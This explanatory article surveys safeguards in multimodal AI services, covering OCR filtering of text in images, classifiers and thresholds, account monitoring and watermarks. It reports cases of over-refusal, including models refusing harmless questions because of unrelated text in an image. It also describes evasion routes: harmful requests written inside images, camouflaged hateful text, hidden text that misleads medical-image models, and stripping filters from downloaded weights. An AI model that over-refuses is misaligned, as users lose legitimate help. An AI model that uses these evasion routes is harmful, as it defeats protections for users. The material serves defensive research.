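# Safeguards for deployed multimodal AI models: text filtering in images, misuse monitoring and image watermarking

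## What happens to a request in an AI service that handles images

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, here text and images. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, a user can submit a photograph and ask what is in it, or ask for a new picture. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products.

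Companies that offer AI models that handle images use several safeguards with different aims. They use filters to prevent harm by blocking a request or an image before the user gets a result. They monitor each account's activity over time to find people who cause harm. They also add watermarks, which are signals hidden in an image's pixels that let a matching detector identify the image later, whether or not it is harmful. Success at one of these aims doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, even a perfect watermark doesn't stop the service from making a fake photograph of a politician.

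A vision-language model, the kind that answers questions about pictures, cuts an image into small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and processes those lists together with the ones that represent the words of the prompt. Text in an image therefore enters the model as part of the image, and a filter that checks only typed text misses it.

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions, as OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes for that model. A diffusion model, such as DALL·E 3, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. An autoregressive model produces the picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence.

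### The path of a request

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a shop front and types a request to change the sign's wording and set the scene in the evening. Checks could run at five points, with different information available at each.

At the first point, the service has only the typed prompt, any earlier turns of the conversation and the account that sent them. Text is quick to check, and a refusal here saves the computation needed to generate anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a check like this, in which a language model compares the request with the company's policy before the image generator receives it. But many instructions are hard to judge without the picture. For example, whether "Put her in this scene" is acceptable depends on who she is and what the scene is.

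Software can check an uploaded image in several ways. It can compute the image's perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that changes little when someone slightly alters the image, and look for a match in a list of known illegal pictures. For pictures that aren't on the list, it can use a classifier, a model that scores how likely content is to belong to a category such as violence. Optical character recognition (OCR) can turn writing in the picture, such as the words on a shop sign, into machine-readable text that an ordinary text filter can check. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) mentions both hash matching and classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. It makes sense to check the image and the prompt together as well as separately, because a photograph and a sentence that are each harmless alone can combine to produce a malicious edit.

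Once the model has generated a picture, the service can check the picture itself as well as the request. This matters because generators do not always draw what the prompt describes. The model may add something violent that nobody asked for, or it may produce a bland picture from a dubious request. If the user asked a question about a photograph instead, the service checks the text of the answer. Either check has to finish before the user sees the result, so a slow check makes the user wait longer. The check also lacks context that more computing cannot supply. The same realistic picture of a man under arrest is harmless if he is a character in a comic and defamatory if he is the user's neighbour.

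Some unsafe images get past all of these checks. In OpenAI's own test of Images 2.5, 1.09% of prompts to one version of the model and 1.41% of prompts to the other produced an unsafe image that the checks would have let the user see. OpenAI designed those prompts to provoke violations, so the figures are not estimates for ordinary traffic.

The fourth point is the stored conversation. The service can look at everything an account has requested, what it received and what the filters refused. Ten refused requests in an hour, each a slight rewording of the last, suggest a purpose that no single request would reveal. Checks at this point don't have to be immediate, so the service can use slower models and human reviewers. OpenAI uses both to look for biological misuse, adds the results of its image checks to the evidence, and in some cases suspends accounts that show a continuing pattern. Its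 investigators also watch for people who return under a new account after a ban, according to OpenAI's description of how it combats child sexual exploitation.

How much the service can learn from stored conversations depends on whether it can tell users apart. When another company builds an app on OpenAI's models, thousands of people may use them through that company's account. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to tie each upload to a user and to send an identifier that helps OpenAI detect abuse. Even with perfect records, the review comes late, and the user may have had the pictures for days.

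The fifth point lies outside the service. Somebody posts the altered shop front on a social network, and a stranger wants to know whether it is a real photograph. The stranger cannot see the prompt or the account history and has only the pixels, which may have been cropped and compressed, and any data still attached to the file. The service therefore has to add evidence of the picture's origin before releasing it. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, a cryptographically signed record of an image's origin and edits, and also embeds a watermark.

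### Checks around the model and training inside it

All of the checks so far are separate from the model that answers or draws. Developers also train the model to behave safely, for example by declining some requests or answering them in a harmless way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards, monitoring and this kind of alignment as different measures. The distinction matters because training changes how many bad pictures the model produces, while the outside checks determine how many of those reach anyone.

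OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports adversarial tests of the system's instant and "thinking" modes. OpenAI had trained the thinking mode to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. Testers ran 3,112 adversarial prompts through the instant mode and got 685 violating images (22.0%). They ran the same prompts through the thinking mode, repeating some to collect enough data, and got 464 violating images in 6,944 attempts (6.7%).

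The outside checks then caught 96.1% of the instant mode's violations but only 87.5% of the thinking mode's. Even so, almost the same share of attempts came out safe in the end, 99.1% for the instant mode and 99.2% for the thinking mode. One plausible reason for the lower catch rate is that training had already removed the blatant cases and left the subtle ones, though the system card includes no test of this.

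A company can enforce checks outside the model because the model runs on the company's computers, where every request has to pass through those checks. A developer loses this control when it releases a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machine and leave out any filter the developer supplied, along with any step that adds a watermark to the finished picture. The developer also can't monitor how the model is used, since it stores no conversations, and it has no account to suspend.

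Safety training remains more effective when a model is downloaded, because it is part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can weaken it with further training. In a technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model for classifying text, OpenAI acknowledges that people can use an open model in ways its developer did not intend. This applies to anything a person can download and run, even a safety tool like gpt-oss-safeguard.

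### Classifiers, thresholds and errors

Most of the checks compare a score with a cut-off. A typical example, OpenAI's free moderation model for developers, returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Only six of the categories apply to images, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. The model checks for hate, harassment and illicit advice only in text, so a hateful slogan in a picture gets no hate score unless another program first extracts the words.

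Another kind of check uses a safety reasoning model, a multimodal model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. A company can change the policy without training a new classifier. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples could still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, which also reasons from a written policy, and that the reasoning could take a lot of time and computing power.

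The threshold, or cut-off, is the score above which a system blocks an image, flags it or reports a match. Three measures describe what happens at a given threshold. To illustrate them, suppose users upload 100 images, of which 20 violate the policy and 80 are harmless. A classifier gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and the service blocks every image that scores above the threshold.

| Threshold | Violations caught (of 20) | Violations missed | Harmless images blocked (of 80) | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
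|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 60% | 86% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 80% | 67% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 19 | 1 | 24 | 95% | 44% | 30% |

Recall is the share of violating images that the check catches, which is 16 out of 20 at a threshold of 0.5. Precision is the share of flagged images that actually violate the rules, which is 16 out of 24 at that threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that the check wrongly flags, here 8 out of 80. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches three more violations but also wrongly blocks 16 more images. The classifier is the same in every row, and the company chooses the threshold based on which kind of mistake it considers worse.

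Precision depends on how common violations are. In the table, they make up a fifth of the images. If they made up one in a thousand instead, with the middle row's recall and false positive rate, 100 out of 100,000 images would be violations. The check would catch 80 of them but also block 9,990 of the 99,900 harmless images, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Even a low false positive rate can therefore be a problem for a big service. At more than half a billion images a day, blocking 0.1% of the harmless ones would mean roughly half a million wrongful blocks every day.

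The same trade-off appears when a company adds another check without changing the thresholds. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) measures this for the image generation built into GPT-4o, using an automated test made from thousands of conversations in which people had tried to defeat the safeguards. With prompt and output blocking only, the system produced unsafe output 4.5% of the time and wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. Adding refusals by the chat model reduced unsafe output to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals to 14.4%. These rates are calculated by subtracting OpenAI's published scores from one. Whether the added check is worthwhile depends on how bad the unsafe results were, which the scores don't measure.

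Published figures often cover only one side of the trade-off between catching violating images and blocking acceptable ones. For the instant mode of Images 2.0, OpenAI reported that the prompt check alone would have caught 529 of the 685 violating images and the image check alone 598. Together they caught 658, a recall of 96.1%, and missed 27. If the two checks had failed independently, they would have missed about 20, so an image that gets past one is somewhat more likely to get past the other. The system card gives no false positive rate, which is needed to judge the checks because blocking every image would also produce a recall of 100%.

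A better classifier can reduce false flags without missing more abuse, whereas changing the threshold trades one for the other. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). By the company's estimate, as reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), it would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Human reviewers would then have about half as many flagged images to look at, and each flag would be about twice as likely to be right. The company fal, an early tester, reported that its reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. That figure is the precision at a high threshold and doesn't measure how much abuse scored too low to be flagged.

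OpenAI also published a model card for this classifier, a document that sets out how a model performs and where it fails. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed it because organisations need precision and recall figures to decide where to set a threshold and when to bring in a human reviewer. They also noted that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported, a gap that an overall recall figure would have hidden. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is considerably more likely to go undetected. Other developers of such classifiers do not publish model cards, so Rodriguez and colleagues could not say whether OpenAI's classifier is better or worse than the rest.

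Watermark detectors also have thresholds, and the same measures apply to them, but they check whether an image carries the watermark rather than whether it breaks a rule. A false positive here is an unmarked image that the detector classifies as marked, which could mean telling a photographer that a genuine photograph was made by an AI model.

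## How text inside an image is read and filtered

If a user photographs a handwritten question and types only a short line asking for an answer, a filter for typed prompts never receives the question. But the model can read the handwriting and may well answer.

When OpenAI added image input to GPT-4 in September 2023, it was worried that images could contain prompts designed to bypass the model's safety training. Software can search typed text for known prompts of this kind, but it can't search a screenshot of one without first extracting the text. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), an early public account of a remedy, describes running images through an OCR tool and then computing moderation scores on the extracted text, in addition to the existing check on typed words.

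OpenAI also made screenshots of a set of requests that the model should refuse, and the launch system refused 100% of them. That result reflects both the model's training and the surrounding refusal system, so it doesn't show how much the OCR check contributed. OCR can't help when a photograph replaces a word, because there are no letters to read. To handle that case, OpenAI trained the model on requests that mixed words and pictures.

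Since then, companies have added models that classify the image directly. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced a classifier for developers that accepts images as well as text. In ChatGPT's image generator, a safety reasoning model now checks all input text and images, as well as the generated image. The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't mention a separate OCR step, so this model presumably reads any writing itself. Microsoft still offers OCR as a setting in its moderation service, which analyses the extracted text together with the image. The service reads at most 1,000 characters per image, so it checks only part of a full-page screenshot.

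### From pixels to a decision

The software first looks for regions of the image that contain writing and draws a box around each one. In a photograph of a café notice board, these might be a poster, a printed list of opening hours and a handwritten card. The later steps process only the boxed regions, so if the software misses the card, the text filter can't check it. Small, slanted or faint writing is hard to find, and some people deliberately camouflage text.

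Next, the software converts each box into characters. A typical recogniser estimates how likely each character is at each position and picks the most likely sequence. Many recognisers also favour sequences that form common words. This helps when a blurred "m" could be read as "rn", but it can turn an unusual name or slang term into an ordinary word.

The software then has to put the pieces of text in order. Reading straight across the notice board would join half a line of the poster to half a line of the opening hours. Such errors can split up a threat so that the filter misses it, or create a threat that nobody wrote. Multimodal models can make a similar mistake without any OCR tool. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4V sometimes merged two nearby labels in a scientific diagram, producing terms that don't exist.

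The software then normalises the text, reducing different spellings of a word to one form. It might convert capitals to lower case, rejoin words hyphenated across lines, and replace characters from other alphabets that look the same as Latin letters. Normalising too much causes errors. For example, a rule that turns every "0" into an "o" also garbles prices and phone numbers. One solution is to score both the original and the normalised text.

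The system then joins the extracted text to the typed prompt, ideally with labels showing which words came from the image and which the user typed. Suppose a caretaker uploads a photograph of racist graffiti and asks how to get it off a brick wall. The extracted words look like hate speech on their own, and the typed question doesn't specify what needs removing. A classifier that receives both, with labels, might recognise that the user is asking about cleaning.

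Finally, a classifier scores the combined text and the service compares the score with a threshold. The service can then block or allow the image, or send it to a slower model or a human reviewer if the recogniser was unsure of many characters. OpenAI advises developers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

### How reading errors affect the filter

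Engineers measure OCR accuracy with the character error rate (CER):

CER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of characters the software replaced with wrong ones (substitutions), D is the number it left out (deletions), I is the number it added (insertions), and N is the number of characters in the true text. If a sign reads "closed on sunday" and the software returns "c1osed onn sundy", it has made three errors in 16 characters, one of each type, so the CER is about 19%.

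A filter that looks for exact phrases can miss them even when the CER is low. If the software misreads each character 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, it reads a 25-character phrase correctly with probability 0.99^25, or about 78%. The filter would therefore miss the phrase about 22% of the time. With a 5% error rate, it would miss the phrase about 72% of the time.

Text-recognition errors cluster where the image is blurred or the lettering is unusual. At the same average error rate, more phrases are therefore read correctly than if the errors were independent, but a few become gibberish.

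A filter can tolerate some errors by accepting near matches. In the 1% example, the phrase has at most one wrong character about 97% of the time, so allowing one mismatch catches most of the phrases that an exact match would miss. It also produces more false positives, because many harmless words are one letter away from an offensive one.

OCR errors affect classifiers less than exact-match lists because classifiers score the passage as a whole. If OCR garbles two words in a threatening paragraph of 60, the other 58 still carry most of the meaning. A one-word insult on a sign gives the classifier much less context to make up for an error.

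### Why OCR still matters beside image classifiers

OCR remains useful because a classifier that accepts images may still check some categories only in text, as OpenAI's moderation model does with hate, harassment and illicit advice. OpenAI's current developer guide also lists sexual content involving minors as text-only. If a developer sends an image with no accompanying text, the model returns a score of 0 for every text-only category.

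That zero means that the model didn't check, but it looks the same as the score for harmless content. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs to look at the response's list of the input types that each score applies to.

The text classifier would make errors even if OCR were perfect. OpenAI reported its moderation model's results on public text samples as the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The model scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.790 for hate and 0.747 for illicit advice. These scores depend partly on how common each kind of violation is in the test set, so small differences between categories don't mean much. But the larger gap between sexual content and the other two suggests that hate and illicit advice, which are among the categories that most need OCR, are also harder to classify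 once the text has been extracted.

### Whether models refuse requests written in pictures

A text filter for images matters less if the model refuses a request written in an image as reliably as a typed one. Multimodal models read text in images with their own layers, without a separate OCR tool. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and located the bands of layers where words from a picture become usable. The position of these bands depended on the model's architecture. If a model learned to refuse mainly from typed requests, that training might not carry over fully to requests it reads in images.

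*Text2VLM* (Downer, Craven and colleagues, 2025) tested this by moving the harmful words in existing typed test sets into images. It used four sets of harmful requests, covering cyberattacks, medical harm and hate speech, and one harmless set as a control. All four models tested refused less often after the conversion. The drop was largest for medical requests, which the models had mostly refused when typed. For some of the other sets, the models had refused so few typed requests that there was little room for a drop.

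The conversion also made requests harder for the models to understand, even harmless ones, so a model might fail to refuse because it didn't understand the request. Downer and colleagues therefore counted an answer as unsafe only if it was relevant to the request, and refusals still fell among the requests that the models understood. They tested two sizes each of LLaVA 1.6 and VILA 1.5, which are older open models that were poor at reading text in images. They expected leading commercial models to understand the converted requests much better, but didn't test any.

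Newer open models do better. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, measured how often ten models refused requests covering 472 harmful aims. In one condition the user typed the harmful request, and in another the harmful text appeared only in the image, next to a neutral typed question. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused.

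| Model | Typed, no image | Typed, with a blank image | Written in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 87.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.0 | 97.6 |
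| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 |

For seven of the ten models, putting the request in the image changed the refusal rate by five percentage points or less. The other three refused 12 to 18 points less often. The blank image is a useful control because *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that just attaching one made models clearly more or less likely to refuse in 17 of 22 test settings. Compared with the blank-image column, the drop in refusals shrinks to about 6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 10 for GLM-4.1V, but grows to 23 for Qwen3-VL-2B. The old weakness therefore remains in some models and has nearly gone in others, and a company can't assume either without testing its own model.

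Models can also refuse harmless questions because of text in an image. When Li and colleagues paired a harmless typed question with an image containing unrelated harmful text, the models refused between 11% and 60% of the time. With no image, they refused the same kind of question at most 6% of the time. The caretaker with the graffiti could be refused for this reason even if every filter outside the model let the request through.

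### Three filter designs

The simplest design is OCR followed by a text classifier. It takes relatively little compute, a company can reuse the classifier it already has for typed prompts, and a reviewer can see exactly which words caused a block. But the classifier receives only the text, so it can't distinguish a friendly caption under one photograph from the same words used as a threat under another.

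A staged pipeline keeps some information about the picture and reserves the slower processing for images that seem to need it. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built to protect children online. A visual classifier and an object detector screen every image in 11.7 milliseconds. If the image appears suspicious or unclear, or if the system detects text in it, a second stage extracts the words. A language model with 7 billion parameters then processes those words with the names of the detected objects and classifies the image. The model doesn't receive the pixels, which keeps the whole process down to 120 milliseconds.

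The average processing time depends on how many images need the second stage. If one in five did, the average would be about 33 milliseconds. A service that handles mostly screenshots and memes would take close to the full 120 milliseconds for nearly every image.

Panchal and colleagues tested the system on 1,054 images from a public collection, of which 683 contained unsafe sexual content. They compared it with LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, two multimodal models trained to judge whether images are safe. They also picked out 44 images that were unsafe mainly because of their text.

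| System | Recall, all images | Precision, all images | Recall, 44 text images | Precision, 44 text images | Time per image, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny, visual stage only | 89.0% | 82.1% | not reported | not reported | 11.7 ms |
| KidsNanny, both stages | 89.3% | 83.2% | 100% | 75.8% | 120 ms |
| LlavaGuard | 83.0% | 86.2% | 56.0% | 66.7% | 4,138 ms |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 93.6% | 65.0% | 84.0% | 60.0% | 1,136 ms |

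On the full set, the second stage raised accuracy only from 80.3% to 81.4%. On balance, it wrongly flagged ten fewer harmless images and caught two more unsafe ones.

KidsNanny's 100% recall on text images was measured on only 25 unsafe images, out of 44 in total. A system with a true recall of 89% would catch all 25 about one time in twenty. KidsNanny also wrongly flagged 8 of the 19 harmless images, a false positive rate of 42%.

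It isn't clear that OCR was responsible for the 100% either, because Panchal and colleagues didn't run the visual stage alone on the 44 images. The second stage added only two detections overall, so the visual stage may already have flagged most of the 25. Or the second stage may have found many new cases and wrongly cleared almost as many that the visual stage had flagged.

The team built the system, chose the 44 images and ran the tests itself, and it keeps the model private, so outsiders can't repeat the work. The comparison also puts ShieldGemma 2 at a disadvantage, because its developers had said that danger from the combination of text and picture was beyond its scope. *SafeVision* (2025) reports under 100 milliseconds per image for a multimodal safety model, so a model that looks at pixels doesn't have to take a second or more, though a fair comparison of speed would need the same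 hardware.

A third design describes the whole image in words before the final judgement. Gou, Chen and colleagues published one such method, ECSO, in *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024). They had noticed that models which gave harmful answers when a picture was present usually refused the same request without it. The models were also good at recognising that their own answers were harmful, and two of the five tested were right more than 95% of the time.

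ECSO uses both observations. The model first answers the request normally and then judges whether its answer is harmful. If it finds no harm, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the model describes the image with the user's question in mind, then answers again from that description alone, with an added instruction to be harmless and ethical. A harmful phrase in the image then reaches the model as ordinary text, which its safety training handles better.

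On images of harmful text, ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless answers from 48.1% to 90.3%, averaged over eight kinds of harm. (The paper prints the starting average as 31.7%, but its category figures and its stated gain of 42.2 points both give 48.1%.) Some of the improvement may come from the added instruction rather than from removing the image. Gou and colleagues also left out five other kinds of harm because models did badly on them even with typed text, and ECSO can't restore safe behavior that the text-only model never had.

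The method needs no new training, and harmless requests require only one extra step, the self-check. But it fails if the self-check misses a harmful first answer, and a description can leave out a detail that the user needs. The case for the method is also weaker now that many models refuse requests written in an image nearly as often as typed ones. The idea of describing content before judging it is still used in another form. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists written descriptions of the scenes in a generated video among the material that its safety models check.

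### Text that the model draws

Image generators used to produce garbled lettering. By March 2025, OpenAI was describing GPT-4o's image generation as reliable at putting text into pictures, and Images 2.0 can draw dense text and infographics. A generated image can therefore contain instructions that a filter would block in a written reply.

OpenAI tested whether infographics from Images 2.0 could help a novice make dangerous biological substances. An expert on biological weapons judged that, in a limited number of cases, the infographics were accurate enough that they might help. In response, the company wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, which its safety reasoning model applies to all inputs and outputs. It tested this check on 772 images and reported precision and recall comparable to those of its text-based systems, without giving the numbers. For Images 2.5, OpenAI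 had the model write its answers to biology and cybersecurity test questions inside an image, then graded them. The model stayed below the company's threshold for high capability in both fields.

Checking the prompt catches some of this content, because users often type the words they want to see. But the thinking mode of Images 2.0 can search the web and work out the content of an infographic itself, so the finished image may contain sentences that aren't in the prompt. The text in the image therefore has to be checked too. Microsoft says it does this with OCR and language analysis, and doesn't display an image if the text in it is harmful.

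Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, tested such a check by asking five image generators to draw offensive words, extracting the text with OCR and passing it to a toxicity classifier. The classifier recognised all the words in the original prompts. When given the OCR text, it caught 91% of the images from FLUX, the generator with the best lettering, 76% from Stable Diffusion 3 and only 50% from SDXL. Small spelling mistakes often made the classifier miss words that people could still recognise. Some of SDXL's images may have contained little readable text, so the images the classifier missed aren't necessarily all dangerous.

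Filters designed for nudity and violence did worse on the same images, so they are a poor substitute for reading the words. Kumar and colleagues tried two such filters. The better one caught 46% of the images from FLUX, and the other caught 16%.

Some drawn text is offensive only in certain settings. Kumar and colleagues give the example of "yellow fever", which means a disease when written on a hospital wall but can refer to a racial sexual preference beside certain groups of people. Even perfect OCR wouldn't help a text classifier tell these uses apart, since the words are the same in both images.

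A developer could instead change the generator so that it no longer draws offensive words. Kumar and colleagues tried existing methods for this and found that they damaged harmless text almost as much as offensive text. Safe-CLIP, for example, increased a measure of the difference between the requested and drawn text by 2.77 for offensive words and 2.75 for harmless ones. They then retrained the part of the generator that interprets the prompt, using pairs of offensive words and similarly spelled harmless ones. They report that this suppressed offensive text while preserving the quality of images and other text. The method depends on the kind of text encoder that many diffusion models use, and it can't be applied directly to newer autoregressive generators.

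## What text filters miss

A text filter for images can fail in four ways. The OCR software may not read words that a person or the model can. The model may read words that people don't notice. Harmless words may become hateful next to a particular picture. The text may be in a language or script that the OCR software or the classifier handles poorly.

### Words hidden in a scene

Some images contain words without ordinary lettering. Shells on a beach can spell a word, or the layout of a whole scene, including people's hair and clothes, can form one. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes CamHarmTI, a test built from more than 4,500 posts with such images. In each post, the hidden word completes a sentence and makes the post harmful.

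They tested 12 models, including GPT-4o. It read all the words when they appeared in black on white, and 90.6% when objects spelled them out. It read only 6.8% when slight changes in brightness formed the words, and 0.3% when scene elements did. The best of the 12 models read 2.1% of the words formed by scene elements, although eight of the 12 read at least 96% of the plain ones. (The paper's abstract attributes the 2.1% to GPT-4o, but the detailed results show that it belongs to LLaVA-1.5-7B.)

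Four people who knew that the images contained words found 95.75% of the words formed by scene elements. The group was small, but each person looked at 100 such images, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

Another 114 people judged six posts without knowing about the hidden words. They rated the scene posts harmful 71% of the time on phones and 64% on desktop computers. Some of them may have done so without finding the hidden word, because the rest of a post can make it seem harmful. LLaVA-1.5-13B rated 39% of the scene posts harmful but read only 0.4% of the words.

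CamHarmTI doesn't show how common the problem is on social media, because Li and colleagues chose images partly for how poorly OCR read the words at full size. They then checked that people could read the words.

Newer models have the same weakness. *SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models and ten people could read digits, letters and Chinese characters hidden in realistic scenes. As a remedy, it also tried giving the models three extra copies of each image, shrunk and with the fine detail removed. People do something similar when they squint or step back. The table shows the percentage of images that people and four of the models read correctly.

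| Reader | Plain characters | Hidden in a scene | Hidden in a scene, with extra copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.1 | 3.3 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 5.2 | 56.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5 | 3.5 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.2 | 3.8 | 77.2 |
| People | not tested | 99.0 | not tested |

Tu and colleagues attribute the failure to the background's fine texture, which attracts the model's attention. The hidden characters consist mostly of broad areas of light and dark, so removing the fine detail makes them stand out, but GPT-5.2 still missed about half of them.

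*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash et al., September 2026) reports a similar result for six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each of its 300 images contains two overlapping texts, one in thin outlines and one in soft shading. Ten people read the shaded text 96.3% of the time. No model read more than 1% of the shaded texts correctly, even when the team explained in the prompt that there were two texts. When the team shrank the images to 64 pixels across, the models read 94% to 100% of the shaded texts. At that size, neither the models nor the people could read the outlined texts.

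Moderation tools also often miss hateful content hidden in images. For *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,571 images with hidden slurs or hate symbols. The best of six moderation classifiers flagged 21% of the slurs and 24.5% of the symbols, and none of the four commercial ones flagged more than 2% of either. GPT-4o recognised every slur and symbol as hateful when it appeared plainly, but only 2% to 3% of the hidden ones, so its difficulty was in detecting them rather than understanding them.

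### Text that people don't notice

Text can also be too faint for a person to notice but clear enough for a model to read. Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, measured the effect in radiology. They gave ten models 600 brain MRI studies and asked whether each showed a tumour. The models' median accuracy on clean scans was 0.69, so they were poor diagnostic tools, and nobody had validated them for that use.

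When the scans contained text that human reviewers couldn't see, median accuracy fell to 0.43, which is worse than tossing a coin. The median false positive rate was 0.84, so a typical model reported a tumour in most tumour-free scans. Visible text had an even stronger effect. When the image included a radiology report, every model reported a tumour in every tumour-free scan.

Akbasli and colleagues then added protective instructions to the prompt, but with the unnoticed text still present, median accuracy rose only to 0.56. The median false positive rate was still 0.67, and three models continued to report a tumour in every tumour-free scan.

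A moderation filter might not catch text added to a medical scan, even if its OCR read the text perfectly. A sentence that reports a tumour breaks no content policy, so a classifier trained on hate and violence would give it a low score. The problem is that somebody added the text and the model relied on it. Rejecting every scan that contains writing would also exclude the many scans that carry a patient's name or a date.

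Akbasli and colleagues recommend treating text in images as untrusted input, tracking where images come from and requiring a person to verify the result. That person has to examine the scan itself, because searching it for suspicious text would fail.

### Words and pictures that are harmless apart

In 2020 Facebook released Hateful Memes, a dataset for testing whether models can combine words with pictures. It includes harmless look-alikes called benign confounders. For example, a hateful meme might put the caption "They always leave such a mess" over a photograph of a family in religious dress. The same caption over raccoons at a rubbish bin is harmless, and so is the same photograph with a holiday greeting. A text-only classifier can't distinguish the hateful meme from the raccoon version because the captions are identical, and an image-only classifier has the same problem with the holiday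 version.

People also disagree about memes. *AHA-Memes* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which annotators from five countries agreed on only 74% of labels, and those from the United States and India on 67%. The paper's own three annotators, all native Arabic speakers trained on the same guidelines, agreed closely about which Arabic memes were hateful. They scored 0.91 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. A company can therefore get consistent labels from people who share a culture and guidelines, but users elsewhere may not accept those labels.

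Most of the harmless memes in that collection were humorous or sarcastic. These are easy to block by mistake because sarcasm often repeats the attitude it mocks.

*Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (Xing, Chai and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer benchmark of 2,455 memes, 1,318 of them hateful, along with the posts in which they appeared on X, 4chan and the Chinese platform Weibo. The study tested eight models with the meme alone and with the text of the post added. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the study's published precision and recall.

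| Model | Recall, meme alone | Recall, with post | False positive rate, meme alone | False positive rate, with post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 98% | 45% | 70% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 76% | 61% | 24% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91% | 88% | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83% | 87% | 9% | 15% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 58% | 63% | 1% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 89% | 6% | 20% |
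| Gemini-3 | 42% | 60% | 4% | 11% |

LLaVA-1.6-7B called every meme hateful, so it is useless as a filter. Adding the post made the five models at the bottom of the table wrongly flag more memes. With the post, GPT-4o caught nine percentage points more of the hateful memes but wrongly flagged about 20% of the harmless ones, up from 6%. The post should help a model recognise a joke or a quotation, but these models didn't use it well.

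Ordinary traffic is probably harder than this test, because Xing and colleagues excluded memes that remained ambiguous after review. They also dropped images in which OCR found no text, as Kmainasi and colleagues did. A model's score on either collection is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle words that OCR can't read.

### Languages and scripts

OCR works much better for some writing systems than for others. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 158 scripts and counted a sentence as read if at most 5% of its characters were wrong. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, read 95.3% of sentences in Latin script. It read 82.7% in nine other common scripts, including Arabic, Cyrillic and Devanagari, but only 7.7% in the remaining 148.

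The 7.7% average weights every script equally, and some of the 148 are ancient scripts that hardly anyone posts in. But the group also includes Ethiopic, Khmer and Sinhala, which tens of millions of people use. The test images were computer-rendered sentences, some made to look like aged documents, so a photograph of a street sign could well be harder to read.

These errors are difficult to detect because the models often produce fluent text in a script they handle well. For example, a model may return Devanagari when the image contains Gujarati. The text classifier then scores a sentence that isn't in the image, and can score a threat as harmless. A company could catch some of these cases by identifying the script in the image separately and sending the image to a human reviewer if the OCR output is in a different script.

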